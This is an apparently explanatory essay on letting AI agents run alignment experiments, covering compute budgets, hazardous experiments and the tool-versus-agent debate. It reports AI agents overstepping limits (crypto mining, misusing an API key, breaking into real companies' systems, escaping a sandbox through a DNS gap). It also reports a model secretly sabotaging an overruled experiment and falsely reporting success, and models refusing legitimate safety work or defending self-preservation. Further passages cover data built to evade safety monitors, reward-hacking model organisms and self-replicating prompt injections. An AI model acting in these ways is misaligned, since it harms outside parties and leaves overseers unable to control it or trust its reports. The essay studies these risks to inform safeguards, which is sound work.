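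ROME may also have started mining without any plan to use the proceeds. Reinforcement learning makes a model try many actions, and ROME had learned from about a million code repositories, some of which may have contained mining programs, so it could have reproduced commands it had seen. The violations recurred, which makes a one-off accident less likely, but either a habit or a goal could explain the recurrence. The case would be much less ambiguous if the model's reasoning before the mining showed what it expected to gain.

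Either way, the behaviour was dangerous. The developers responded by creating training examples in which an agent encounters a security hazard and chooses a safe way to finish its task.

### An API key meant for something else

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents could train small models. Each agent had internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. An OpenAI model graded the answers in some of the tests, so the researchers gave the agents an API key, a credential that lets a program use a paid service. They told the agents to use it only for grading.

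One agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex Max, was training a model to write creatively. About two and a half hours in, it noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's service. Its next several attempts produced a model that wrote garbled text. Around seven hours in, it considered using the service to produce 200 to 500 writing prompts and responses, then ran a program to do so, never mentioning the restriction again.

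Rank and colleagues think that when the agent broke the rule, the rule had probably dropped out of its context, the text a model can take into account at one time. The agent used the key as a shortcut on one task, to get training data for the model it was struggling with. The paper's abstract refers more generally to agents using API keys "they find", but the detailed account describes one such instance, in which the researchers had supplied the key.

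Other results from PostTrainBench are evidence against a general drive for computing power. Many agents stopped well before their ten hours were up, and some typically quit after two or three. Among agents using the same software, longer runs tended to score higher, so the agents that stopped early were probably giving up some improvement. When Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, the agents often stopped before using ten, and the researchers abandoned the experiment.

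An agent that valued computing power for its usefulness would probably use what it already had. These agents may have judged that they were done, and some were right that more time would have helped little. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for the full ten. A more capable agent might make better use of long runs and so have more reason to want them.

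### How to give an agent a budget

PostTrainBench gives agents a fixed grant of ten hours on a single processor, and researchers still use it. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives newer agents the same grant. A fixed grant is easy to enforce and makes agents easy to compare, but an agent whose best experiment needs an eleventh hour must either give it up or break the rules.

An agent's grant can also be extendable. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes AI agents that carry out studies with human participants, the coding agent can adjust its own time limit up to a ceiling. The AI Scientist could have used a permitted extension like this to finish a slow experiment instead of editing the limit. Extensions could also require a person's approval, but an agent that gets more computing power for promising results would then have a reason to exaggerate them.

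A metered grant limits spending as well as time. *CodeScientist* (2025) set a total cost limit of $10. Each round of debugging could run for at most 90 minutes and use at most $1 of language-model calls. All rounds together could take at most six hours, enough for four full-length rounds. Small limits like these keep one bad idea from using up the budget for the rest.

Developers could go further and subtract the cost of computing from the agent's score. As in the $20 example, this would give the agent a reason to stop when more runs were no longer worth the money. But it would also make unmetered computing more attractive. If an agent is charged for its own processors but can use someone else's API key for free, the charge would encourage it to use the key.

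Credentials need separate limits because a stolen or misused key can give an agent access to far more than its original grant. PostTrainBench could have kept its key away from the agent by storing it on a separate grading server, as Anthropic did with the correct labels in its weak-to-strong study. *OpenAI4S* (2026) takes a similar approach to scientific work more generally. Its agents reach some services through an audited interface, and a ledger that allows new entries but no deletions records their actions. The permission checks can stop some misuse before it happens, and the ledger helps people find misuse afterward.

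Removing an unnecessary resource is safer than telling an agent not to use it. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI that learned to control the plasma in a fusion reactor by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This kept the plasma stable but strained the machine so much that the physicists feared it would break. The researchers removed the AI's access to those coils and retrained it, and it learned to control the plasma without them.

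Network access is harder to remove because many research tasks need it. The PostTrainBench agents had to find their own training data online, so cutting them off would have changed the task. After the AI Scientist's mishaps, its developers recommended blocking internet access except to a service that searches scientific papers. ROME's tunnel shows why such a block must cover outgoing connections. Where possible, researchers can download the data in advance and give the agent a copy, so it can experiment without a connection.

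## Which alignment experiments are dangerous for an AI to run alone?

An agent can stay within its computing budget and still run an experiment that does harm. The experiments Anthropic's agents ran in the two studies carried little risk. Chen and colleagues, for example, had agents train small models to behave better, and a failed attempt produced a slightly worse small model. Other alignment experiments are riskier. Some deliberately create a dangerous model or dataset, and some test whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as hacking. An experiment can also affect systems outside its sandbox, or produce a result that would help someone do harm.

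A single experiment can involve several of these hazards. Researchers who test whether a model can escape from a sandbox are testing a dangerous ability, relying on containment that the model may defeat, and perhaps writing down a way to escape.

### Models trained to be dangerous

Model organisms, named after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study, are AI models that researchers have trained to have a dangerous trait. Because the researchers know what the trait is, they can check whether an audit or a lie detector finds it. They can also test remedies without waiting for the trait to appear in a product.

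Making a misaligned model can be easy. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tuning nine openly available models, with half a billion to 32 billion weights, and all nine became misaligned. The danger grows with the model's ability. The smallest misaligned models do little harm even if they escape, because a model that can barely write a working program can't do much hacking.

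Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited, or could have exploited, to get rewards without doing the task. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Another AI model made up the response to every tool call, so none of these actions reached a real computer. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much better in the hacking simulations.

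That is useful evidence that reward hacking in training can lead to serious misbehaviour elsewhere. The experiment also left Anthropic with a capable model that had all these habits. People decided to build it and give it only simulated tools. An agent studying the same question might reasonably propose the same experiment, because a result from a large model is better evidence about the models that companies sell. Agents already do some work of this kind, such as Arcadia Impact's project on backdoors that survive fine-tuning.

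An agent could also create a misaligned model by accident. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. An agent that writes its own training environments could introduce the same problems, which might not show up in the score it is trying to raise.

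### Training data that passes inspection

Developers screen training data for harmful content, partly because bad data can make a model misaligned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. They told a Claude model to write data that would pass the monitor but make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded. An oracle couldn't have practised like this, because it never sees how its answers turn out.

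The researchers never deployed the resulting models, and the monitor is only one of several defences. They also deliberately favoured the attacker by letting it practise against Anthropic's monitor. An outsider probably couldn't do that, so the result doesn't show how easily an outsider could poison a real model. An agent working inside the company has a better chance to practise, since improving the monitors may be part of its job.

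Balcells Obeso and colleagues want to use such examples to test and improve future monitors, which is a good reason to look for them. But the dataset is dangerous to keep because it looks harmless. If an agent saved it to a shared store without a clear label, another agent could train on it, and a person who read the data might see nothing wrong.

### Hacking exercises on the real internet

The best-documented containment failures of 2026 happened in tests of hacking ability. A company needs to know how well its model can hack before releasing it, so Anthropic used exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. An outside partner had built the exercises. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, it did. In four incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

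Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the site where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

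Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the system had nothing to do with the exercise. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

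Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as mainly operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements at face value. In September 2026, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and also blamed two kinds of misalignment. One was recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. The other was biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

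To test for biased reasoning, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single outputs from the run, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to read those outputs as signs of a real system.

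The four incidents involved single models doing a task people had chosen, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. It also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four. Still, they are evidence against relying on a research agent to notice when an experiment has left the sandbox, because having a task to finish can bias the agent's judgement of where it is.

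A separate monitor can help, depending on what it reads. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which review the model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. The test with fresh copies suggests that a reviewer might do better if it saw the outputs without the agent's explanation.

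Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests of unreleased models until it had new safeguards in place. It now asks testing partners to cut off internet access by default and check the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that can't solve a task often look for a way around it. Prompts should also tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying that there is none. That instruction still applies if the model finds a connection, whereas a model that was told there was no internet may doubt that the connection is real.

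### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's incident was less severe and happened during training. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's statement, an agent working on an information-retrieval task on September 20 tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the sandbox's filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot.

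OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later. An agent can still do a lot in 18 minutes. Training already penalised escapes of this kind, so the model had either not learned to avoid them or not applied what it learned here.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It blocked the gap at two independent layers, abandoned the training run and planned to start a new one with more alignment training. Frontier training resumed on October 1.

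OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, describes moving training and evaluation offline and having the company's strongest models attack the new barriers. The models looked for ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Only a capable AI can do this safety research at such a scale, but the work also gives that AI practice at escaping and a record of what worked.

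### Results that are dangerous to share

On September 25, the day it announced the pause, OpenAI published a report on self-replicating prompt injections. An agent that obeys one of these hidden instructions also passes it to other agents, much as a computer worm spreads. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI found the attack by having AI models attack and defend against each other in simulations, and saw no real-world effect. OpenAI published the finding because the attack pattern was new.

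Nothing had escaped, and the models were doing what the researchers wanted. The remaining danger was that knowledge of the attack could help someone launch one. Companies that run agents need the same knowledge to defend themselves. The benefit of publishing depends on how much detail the report includes and how soon defenders can act on it, and people can weigh both before releasing anything.

Research agents that use a common forum or code store decide whether to share a finding every time they post. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, eight other agents could read a finding before any person did. That was harmless when the finding was a way to weight training examples. If it were a way to get past a safety monitor, other agents might build on it, and the text could later end up in a new model's training data.

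### What changes when an AI starts the run

A careless person can cause any of these problems too. People left the internet connection open in Anthropic's exercises, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments. An AI that starts its own runs adds risks that differ by hazard.

| Hazard | What an AI working alone adds | What people can settle in advance |
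|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model or dataset | It may choose a larger model or a stronger effect to get a better score | Which models it can train, and where it must store the results |
| A test of a dangerous ability | It may keep trying after a person would have stopped | Which systems are in scope, and when to give up |
| Failed containment | It may misjudge whether its surroundings are real | Whether any outside connection exists |
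| A hazardous result | It may share the result before anyone has read it | Which findings go to a person first |

Dangerous experiments are harder to catch when an agent can start them quickly. A human researcher who wants to train a dangerous model usually has to ask for computing power and explain the project to colleagues, any of whom might object. An agent that already has computing power allocated to it can go from an idea to a training run in minutes.

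The agent may also have a stake in the outcome. A scheming agent that helps train its successor could use a legitimate project on backdoors to learn how to install one in that model. The agent might use what it learns in ways a person wouldn't, even though a small model organism is itself no more dangerous when an AI trains it.

### When the research assistant refuses

An AI can act as a safeguard by declining to run an experiment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute often saw this when they tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). Examples of sabotage in the institute's short summary of the work, *Investigating models for misalignment*, include weakening safety guardrails and putting subtle bugs into systems for overseeing AI.

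The tests covered four models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An AI evaluator played the user and made up the results of the assistant's tool calls. The researchers varied the goal of the research, the method, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model. A typical task was to write training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself.

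An AI judge flagged a few runs as possible sabotage. People read a sample of these and found only false alarms, mostly because the assistant had a reasonable excuse for underperforming. Souly and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. When asked, the Claude models could also tell the sabotage scenarios from real use fairly well, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would act in real use.

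Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the work. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The models sometimes said that an AI shouldn't help train itself, or that such a broad change to a production model needed human approval. These are sensible reasons, and they amount to asking for review before the change takes effect. At other times the models objected to the aim of the research, arguing for instance that self-preservation was valid in some circumstances and that the researchers shouldn't remove it.

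That second kind of refusal is a problem for safety research because an AI that declines to help make its successors easier to shut down is protecting a trait that people may need to change. The refusals also depended more on the subject of the research than on its danger. Overall, the models refused just as often when the project would alter some other model as when it would alter the assistant itself.

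The same thing happened twice in the institute's own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing scenarios from this study on the grounds that the research involved deception, even though the formatting itself was very safe. On another project, it refused to edit transcripts to make them look like real use to models. It complied after a researcher explained in writing why the work was important, but the early Opus 4.5 still refused.

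A refusal does little harm when a person is present to give the task to someone else, but an agent working alone may stop. In the simulations where nobody was present, the models often reported that they had finished without attempting the task. After two or three automatic reminders, some did the work. Refusal is therefore a weak safeguard against dangerous experiments, since an automated system can keep sending reminders.

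Safeguards around a model can also limit what an experiment can test. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave an OpenAI model 12 hours to restore safety training that had been removed from a small model. They left biological and medical questions out of both the practice and held-out tests to avoid triggering safeguards. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the repaired model would refuse to help with a biological weapon, which is one of the things people would most want to know.

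The forum writer simeon_c (2026) suspects that safeguards do more damage than this. *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* argues that training models to resist every attempt at misuse makes them paranoid about nearby subjects and may lead them to act against legitimate users. The argument rests on a single incident, but researchers could test it by giving a model a series of tasks that move gradually closer to hacking and checking whether its misbehaviour increases.

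Even an unhelpful refusal is better than hidden resistance, because a refusal shows the team where the disagreement is. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI laboratory where managers had overruled the research agent's objection to an experiment on a model's ability to examine itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it replaced a key input with zeros, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when asked directly.

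Kimi K2.6 also interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, but most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team. Lynch and colleagues searched for a scenario that would provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

### Dangerous topics

Some people worry about what an AI would learn from doing alignment research, whatever experiments it runs. To study how a model might deceive people or escape their control, an AI has to think about human psychology, game theory and computer security. An AI that worked only on a narrow scientific problem could avoid most of these subjects.

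Carlsmith agrees that this is a point in favour of narrower research, such as using AI to develop whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. But he thinks such plans have serious drawbacks, because they generally require holding back AI development for much longer. He also points out that pre-training on internet text already exposes frontier models to these subjects, and avoiding this would require training them very differently from the start. Working on alignment would make them engage with the subjects much more, but he considers the extra risk worth taking.

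This is a good answer to the worry about reading, but it is less convincing for an agent that practises. Reading about sandbox escapes may give a model a rough idea of what to try, but attempting a thousand escapes and seeing each result teaches it what works on a particular company's systems. If developers train the next model on those attempts, it may learn the skill too. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping records of such experiments out of later training, and by giving the work to an AI with no other access to the systems it is learning to attack.

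### Approval rules from biology

Biologists also create dangerous things to study them. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health first issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The guidelines have long sorted experiments by how much approval they need. Some are exempt, some require researchers to notify a local biosafety committee when they begin, and riskier ones must wait for the committee's approval. A few, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to control it, also need approval from the national agency. The local committee must include at least two members from outside the institution.

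A similar scheme would suit alignment agents fairly well. An agent could try to make a small model less sycophantic without asking anyone, and could train a small model organism if it notified a person. It would need approval to give a dangerous trait to a highly capable model or to search for data that gets past a safety monitor. Tests of whether a frontier model can escape might also need approval from outside the company.

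Sorting would keep the number of reviews manageable. The agents in Chen and colleagues' main study proposed 1,601 methods. If a committee spent half an hour on each, it would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to review work that took the agents at most two days per failure. If only 1% of the methods needed approval, the committee could finish in a day.

Hazards are harder to recognise in advance in AI experiments than in biology. Biologists can usually start from what they know about an organism, since a virus that causes a deadly disease is dangerous before anyone alters it. Nobody looking at the insecure-code dataset would have expected that training on it would make models misaligned in general. An approval system for AI experiments would therefore sometimes put one in the wrong category, so it would also need to check the trained model before anyone used it for something else.

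Containment also differs because an AI agent can search its sandbox for weaknesses, whereas a virus escapes through accidents such as a torn glove. A sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. A biosafety committee also assumes that the researcher applying for approval isn't the thing being contained. An AI agent can be both, so reviewers can't rely on its own description of the risk.

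AI experiments are in some ways easier to control than experiments with viruses. Researchers can delete a small model's weights, and the weights don't infect people nearby. Researchers can also give an agent simulated tools, as Anthropic did with its reward-hacking model, whereas a biologist studying how a virus spreads may have to let it spread between animals.

Biology also shows the risk of leaving review until the end. In 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two research teams leave important details out of their papers on H5N1 bird flu. The teams had already made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, and they knew how to make more. The following year, the board supported publishing revised versions of the papers. An agent that posts its results automatically would leave even less time to debate publication.

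The approval therefore has to come before the run, and software can enforce this. In Chen and colleagues' system, a monitor already has to approve an agent's code before training starts, though it mainly checks for cheating. The same monitor could also check for hazardous experiments and block access to the processor until a person approves them.

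## Is running an experiment different in kind from answering a question?

A person who approves an agent's code before it runs does much the same job as a person who decides whether to act on the answer of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Some people therefore see an AI that runs experiments as an oracle whose suggestions are carried out faster. Others think something important changes when code runs without anyone reading it first and the results go back to the AI. If they are right, developers who want to keep some of the oracle's protection need to know which step would remove it.

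### Answers that work like actions

An oracle's answers affect the world when people act on them. Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool was Google Maps, which only displays routes. Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people ask for directions because they intend to drive. Many drivers follow the routes and change the traffic, and giving each driver their own quickest route can make everyone slower. Google also learns about these effects from traffic data sent by drivers' phones. Google Maps therefore already operates without the no-feedback restriction, although each driver can still ignore its advice.

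An AI's answer takes less human work to put into effect when it is a program. Someone has to understand an essay on how to train an honest model and then do the work, whereas they can run a program that trains the model without understanding it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted an oracle to have no manipulators, or means of acting directly on the world, but a computer that runs whatever text the AI writes is a manipulator.

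People can also turn a tool into something like an agent without changing the tool. If a laboratory's managers carry out every plan an AI suggests, the AI and the managers together behave much like an agent. Armstrong's forum post *Tools want to become agents* calls this "an indirect way of making it into an agent". He adds that a tool looking for the best way to achieve a goal should consider everything its operators own, including itself, and that for many goals the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues them. One commenter replied that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would stop. Armstrong answered that the tool could suggest turning itself into an agent and then stop. He is right, but the person reading the plan may still reject it. Alignment researchers made a similar plan themselves when they decided to give AI a sandbox and a computing budget.

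Yudkowsky made a different case for continuity in his reply to Karnofsky. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it and reports the best one. Yudkowsky objected that the sketch didn't explain the hard parts: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, searching through far more plans than the program could check, and explaining the plan it chose. An agent needs to do all of this except the explaining, so he expected tools and agents to be much more alike internally than they appear from the outside. He thought making either one safe would take the same expertise.

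Yudkowsky also thought that explaining a plan was harder than it sounds. If someone asked IBM's chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended moving a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A useful explanation leaves out nearly all of that, so something has to decide what to keep. Yudkowsky suggested that an exact instruction for doing this might tell the AI to predict how each possible explanation would affect the user's beliefs, then choose the one that brings those beliefs closest to the truth. The AI would then be choosing an action for its effect on a person, even if it only gave explanations.

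A research plan can have thousands of details, and a bad summary could leave out the one that matters. This is less of a problem for a route planner, which can draw a line on a map without modelling the driver's mind.

### Choosing what to compute

Branwen argues that an AI is already acting before it gives an answer. Many neural networks use attention, which lets them concentrate on some parts of the input. Some also decide how long to keep working on a problem. In active learning, an algorithm picks the examples it would learn most from and asks people to label them. Other algorithms choose the design of a new network. Branwen sees experiments on the outside world as an extension of these choices, because in every case the system decides what to compute or find out next.

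These choices can make a system much better at its job. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in those games. A system trained only on the human games would have had to guess about those positions.

Yudkowsky gave an example of how even a plain question can seem to require an experiment. Some positions of a Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves to solve. After proving this, researchers took about 15 more years to find a program that could solve any position in 20 moves or fewer, and they needed a cluster of computers to run it. To match them, an oracle would probably have to invent and run a program too. Unless the no-action rule allows this, the oracle can't answer some purely mathematical questions, and allowing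 it means letting the oracle run code that nobody has read.

These examples show that there is no obvious point at which thinking becomes acting, but some actions are still riskier than others. If a network attends to the wrong word, it gives a bad answer that people can throw away. AlphaGo's practice games affected only AlphaGo. But when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public website, other people's computers installed it, and Anthropic couldn't undo that by ignoring Claude's report. The risk depends less on whether something counts as an action than on how far its effects can spread before a person can step in.

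Branwen also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to only communicate, in which case it is a tool, so it can match the best tool and do better whenever acting helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and a planning horizon long enough to benefit from exploration.

The argument that agents are at least as capable as tools is about ability, not safety. An agent can still answer questions without acting, but it holds back only when it expects that acting won't help with its own goal. If that goal is wrong, the agent may act when it shouldn't, which a system with no means of acting can't do. Because an agent can do everything a tool can, it can also make every mistake a tool can, and others besides.

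### When the calculation needs the results

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents depends on whether calculating can be separated from acting. In the part of his critique reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he suggests that intelligence probably involves listing possible actions and scoring each one before taking any of them. If so, programmers can leave out the instruction to act and have the program display its scores instead.

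There is good reason to think that running experiments differs from giving advice. A route planner can finish comparing routes before anyone starts driving, but a research agent has to train models to find out which training method is best, because the scores it compares are the results of its earlier actions. A programmer therefore can't turn the agent into an equally good tool just by deleting the instruction to act.

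An AI that runs experiments also learns from effects it caused. A forecaster that reads an election result learns about elections, while an agent that sees one of its programs reach the internet and another fail learns what its own programs can do. If the agent can also keep files and computing time between steps, it can use one step to prepare for another. A ten-step plan would be much harder for an oracle that forgets everything after each answer.

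*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) explains how both views can be partly right. In most of today's agents, the model only produces text, as an oracle does. A separate program reads the text, runs any commands in it, adds the results to the model's next input and decides when to stop. The same model could write the same text as an oracle or as an agent. The two differ in who controls the memory, the permissions and the decision to stop.

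The paper describes a continuous range, from systems where people and institutions keep these controls to systems where the model has learned to exercise them itself. It predicts a drift toward the latter because developers increasingly train models on the outcomes of long tasks, and models trained this way learn for themselves when to retry, what to remember and when to give up. A learned stopping rule is harder to inspect than one written into the surrounding program, which developers can read.

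A continuous range doesn't make limits pointless. Speed is continuous too, and speed limits are still useful.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have the most developed proposal for getting research help without building an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). It argues that only an AI with all three could pose the dangers the paper describes. The proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could do little except state probabilities.

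The design has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system starts afresh with each query, so the same query always gets the same reply.

A Scientist AI could still help people choose experiments by working out which results would best distinguish between competing theories. Suppose the model in the earlier example became misaligned after being fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and researchers think it equally likely that the bad advice caused this or that any fine-tuning would have. Repeating the training wouldn't show which theory is right, because both predict the same result.

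Training a fresh copy on good advice would be more useful. Suppose the first theory gives this copy a 10% chance of becoming misaligned and the second gives it a 90% chance. If *H*(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability *p*, the expected information gain is:

*H*(0.5) − *H*(0.9) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Settling which theory is right would take one bit of information, and this experiment would provide about half a bit. The Scientist AI would recommend it, people would run or simulate it, and the result would become part of the data for the next round. A second copy of the system would screen the proposed experiments for danger.

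The 2025 paper also describes how to turn this system into an agent. A short program would only have to repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do next, do it, and include the answer and the resulting observations in the next query. So people who think research doesn't need agency also think that feeding results back into the system makes a real difference.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has a more exact rule about feedback, which is that training must not reward or select a predictor because of what happens after people use its predictions. Developers couldn't even choose between two saved versions by checking which had been more accurate in use. But they could add an experiment's outcome to the data for a later training run, as one more observation about the world. The predictor could then learn that a method had failed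 without being rewarded for finding methods that succeed. Anthropic's research agents, by contrast, saw each score and were trying to raise it.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

The theorem groups possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem doesn't supply these numbers. *R* should be small because a predictor could bring about a complicated catastrophe only by underestimating the danger in a coordinated way across many queries, which few predictors would do by chance. *C* should be small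 because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm.

The argument is plausible, but it covers only the predictor. It leaves out harm from honest mistakes and the safety of any agent that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues would put any agency a project needs into separate code that people can audit, and have the predictor block actions that look too dangerous. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the consequences. A predictor could check proposed experiments the same way, but it might miss surprises like the insecure-code result. A good guardrail would have to detect when it couldn't predict an experiment's effects.

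The full system doesn't exist yet. For example, the 2026 paper sets requirements for separating facts from mere claims in the training data but doesn't provide a finished method. For now, the choice is mostly about how to use models that developers have already trained to pursue goals.

### Six ways to run one experiment

In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a lot about what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions but had made little progress in describing it precisely. One way to approach the question is to keep the experiment the same and change only who does what. Suppose a team wants to know whether a small model becomes more honest after training on examples of people admitting mistakes. The first row of the table shows an arrangement suited to an oracle, and the AI does more in each row after that.

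| Who does what | Restrictions lost | What research gains | What a person can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI describes the experiment and a person builds it | None | Ideas and designs | Any part of it, before it exists |
| 2. The AI writes code, which a person reads and runs | None, if the person understands the code | Programming time | The run, or any line of the code |
| 3. A person runs the code unread | Review before effect, in all but name | Reading time | The run, without knowing what it will do |
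| 4. The code runs automatically and only people see the result | Review before effect, and part of the limit on resources | Many runs at any hour | Anything outside preset limits, the next batch, and any use of the result |
| 5. The result also returns to the AI | No feedback, as well as those above | Each attempt can build on the last | The loop, if someone notices a problem in time |
| 6. The AI also keeps memory and a budget, and picks the next question | All three, in full | The AI can pursue surprises without waiting | The budget, the AI's access, and any use of its findings |

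In the first two arrangements, a person reviews the AI's work before it takes effect, but the review is better in the first. Someone who builds an experiment from a description has to understand every part of it to make it work, while someone reading finished code can skim a difficult passage and the program will still run. If the AI's code sends a copy of the training data somewhere it shouldn't, the reader has to notice, whereas a person writing the code would have had no reason to include that step.

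In the third arrangement, a person still formally approves every run by starting it, but approving a program without reading it is closer to trusting its author than to reviewing it. The program may also run with all of that person's permissions. If they are logged in to the company's main code repository, the program may be able to change it, which would give the AI access that nobody decided to give it.

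The fourth arrangement involves less review than the third but can be safer, because the team has to decide in advance what the code may access. The team can run each program in a sandbox with a time limit and no network connection. The AI could write 50 programs at once, and people could keep the method that worked best. Si and colleagues found that such selection can help a lot even without feedback. To keep the no-feedback restriction, the team must also prevent the programs from communicating. If they share a disk, an early program could leave a file that changes what a later one does.

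Sending the result of each experiment back to the AI can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs. Suppose a training method has three settings with ten possible values each, and only one combination works. An AI that has to submit all its guesses in advance may need to try all 1,000 combinations. If the result of each attempt shows whether one particular setting is right, the AI can work out the settings one at a time, in at most 30 attempts.

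If the three settings are instead three steps in escaping from the sandbox, feedback also reduces that search from 1,000 attempts to 30. Real problems seldom divide this neatly, and a monitor might stop the agent after its first suspicious attempt. But feedback can make an almost hopeless search easy, and this is the best reason to consider the fifth arrangement different in kind from the fourth. The model's output may look the same in both, but in the fifth the model can correct its mistakes, including mistakes in trying to get around its limits.

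In the sixth arrangement, people also stop choosing the subject. Suppose the training makes the model more honest about its mistakes but worse at refusing dangerous requests. An AI that picks its own questions could start investigating this at once, which might be very useful. It could also decide that the best way to study dangerous requests is to build a model that complies with all of them. Because it has memory and a budget, it could spend weeks on the project before anyone saw its findings. The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 study came close to this arrangement. They had a lasting record and a grant of computing power, but people had chosen their question.

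A team could go from the first arrangement to the last without deciding to build an agent. It might stop reading the code because the last 200 programs were fine, then automate the button because pressing it had become a formality. A commenter on Armstrong's post asked how to prevent this drift, since every small change can look sensible at the time. One answer is to require a separate, explicit decision before dropping any of the three restrictions.

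### Does it help to have people run the experiments?

Having a person run each experiment is a safeguard only if the person might refuse. Branwen expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. He describes how this happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. By around 2007, the players had become a source of mistakes instead of a protection against them, and human errors, including clicking on the wrong move, decided more and more games.

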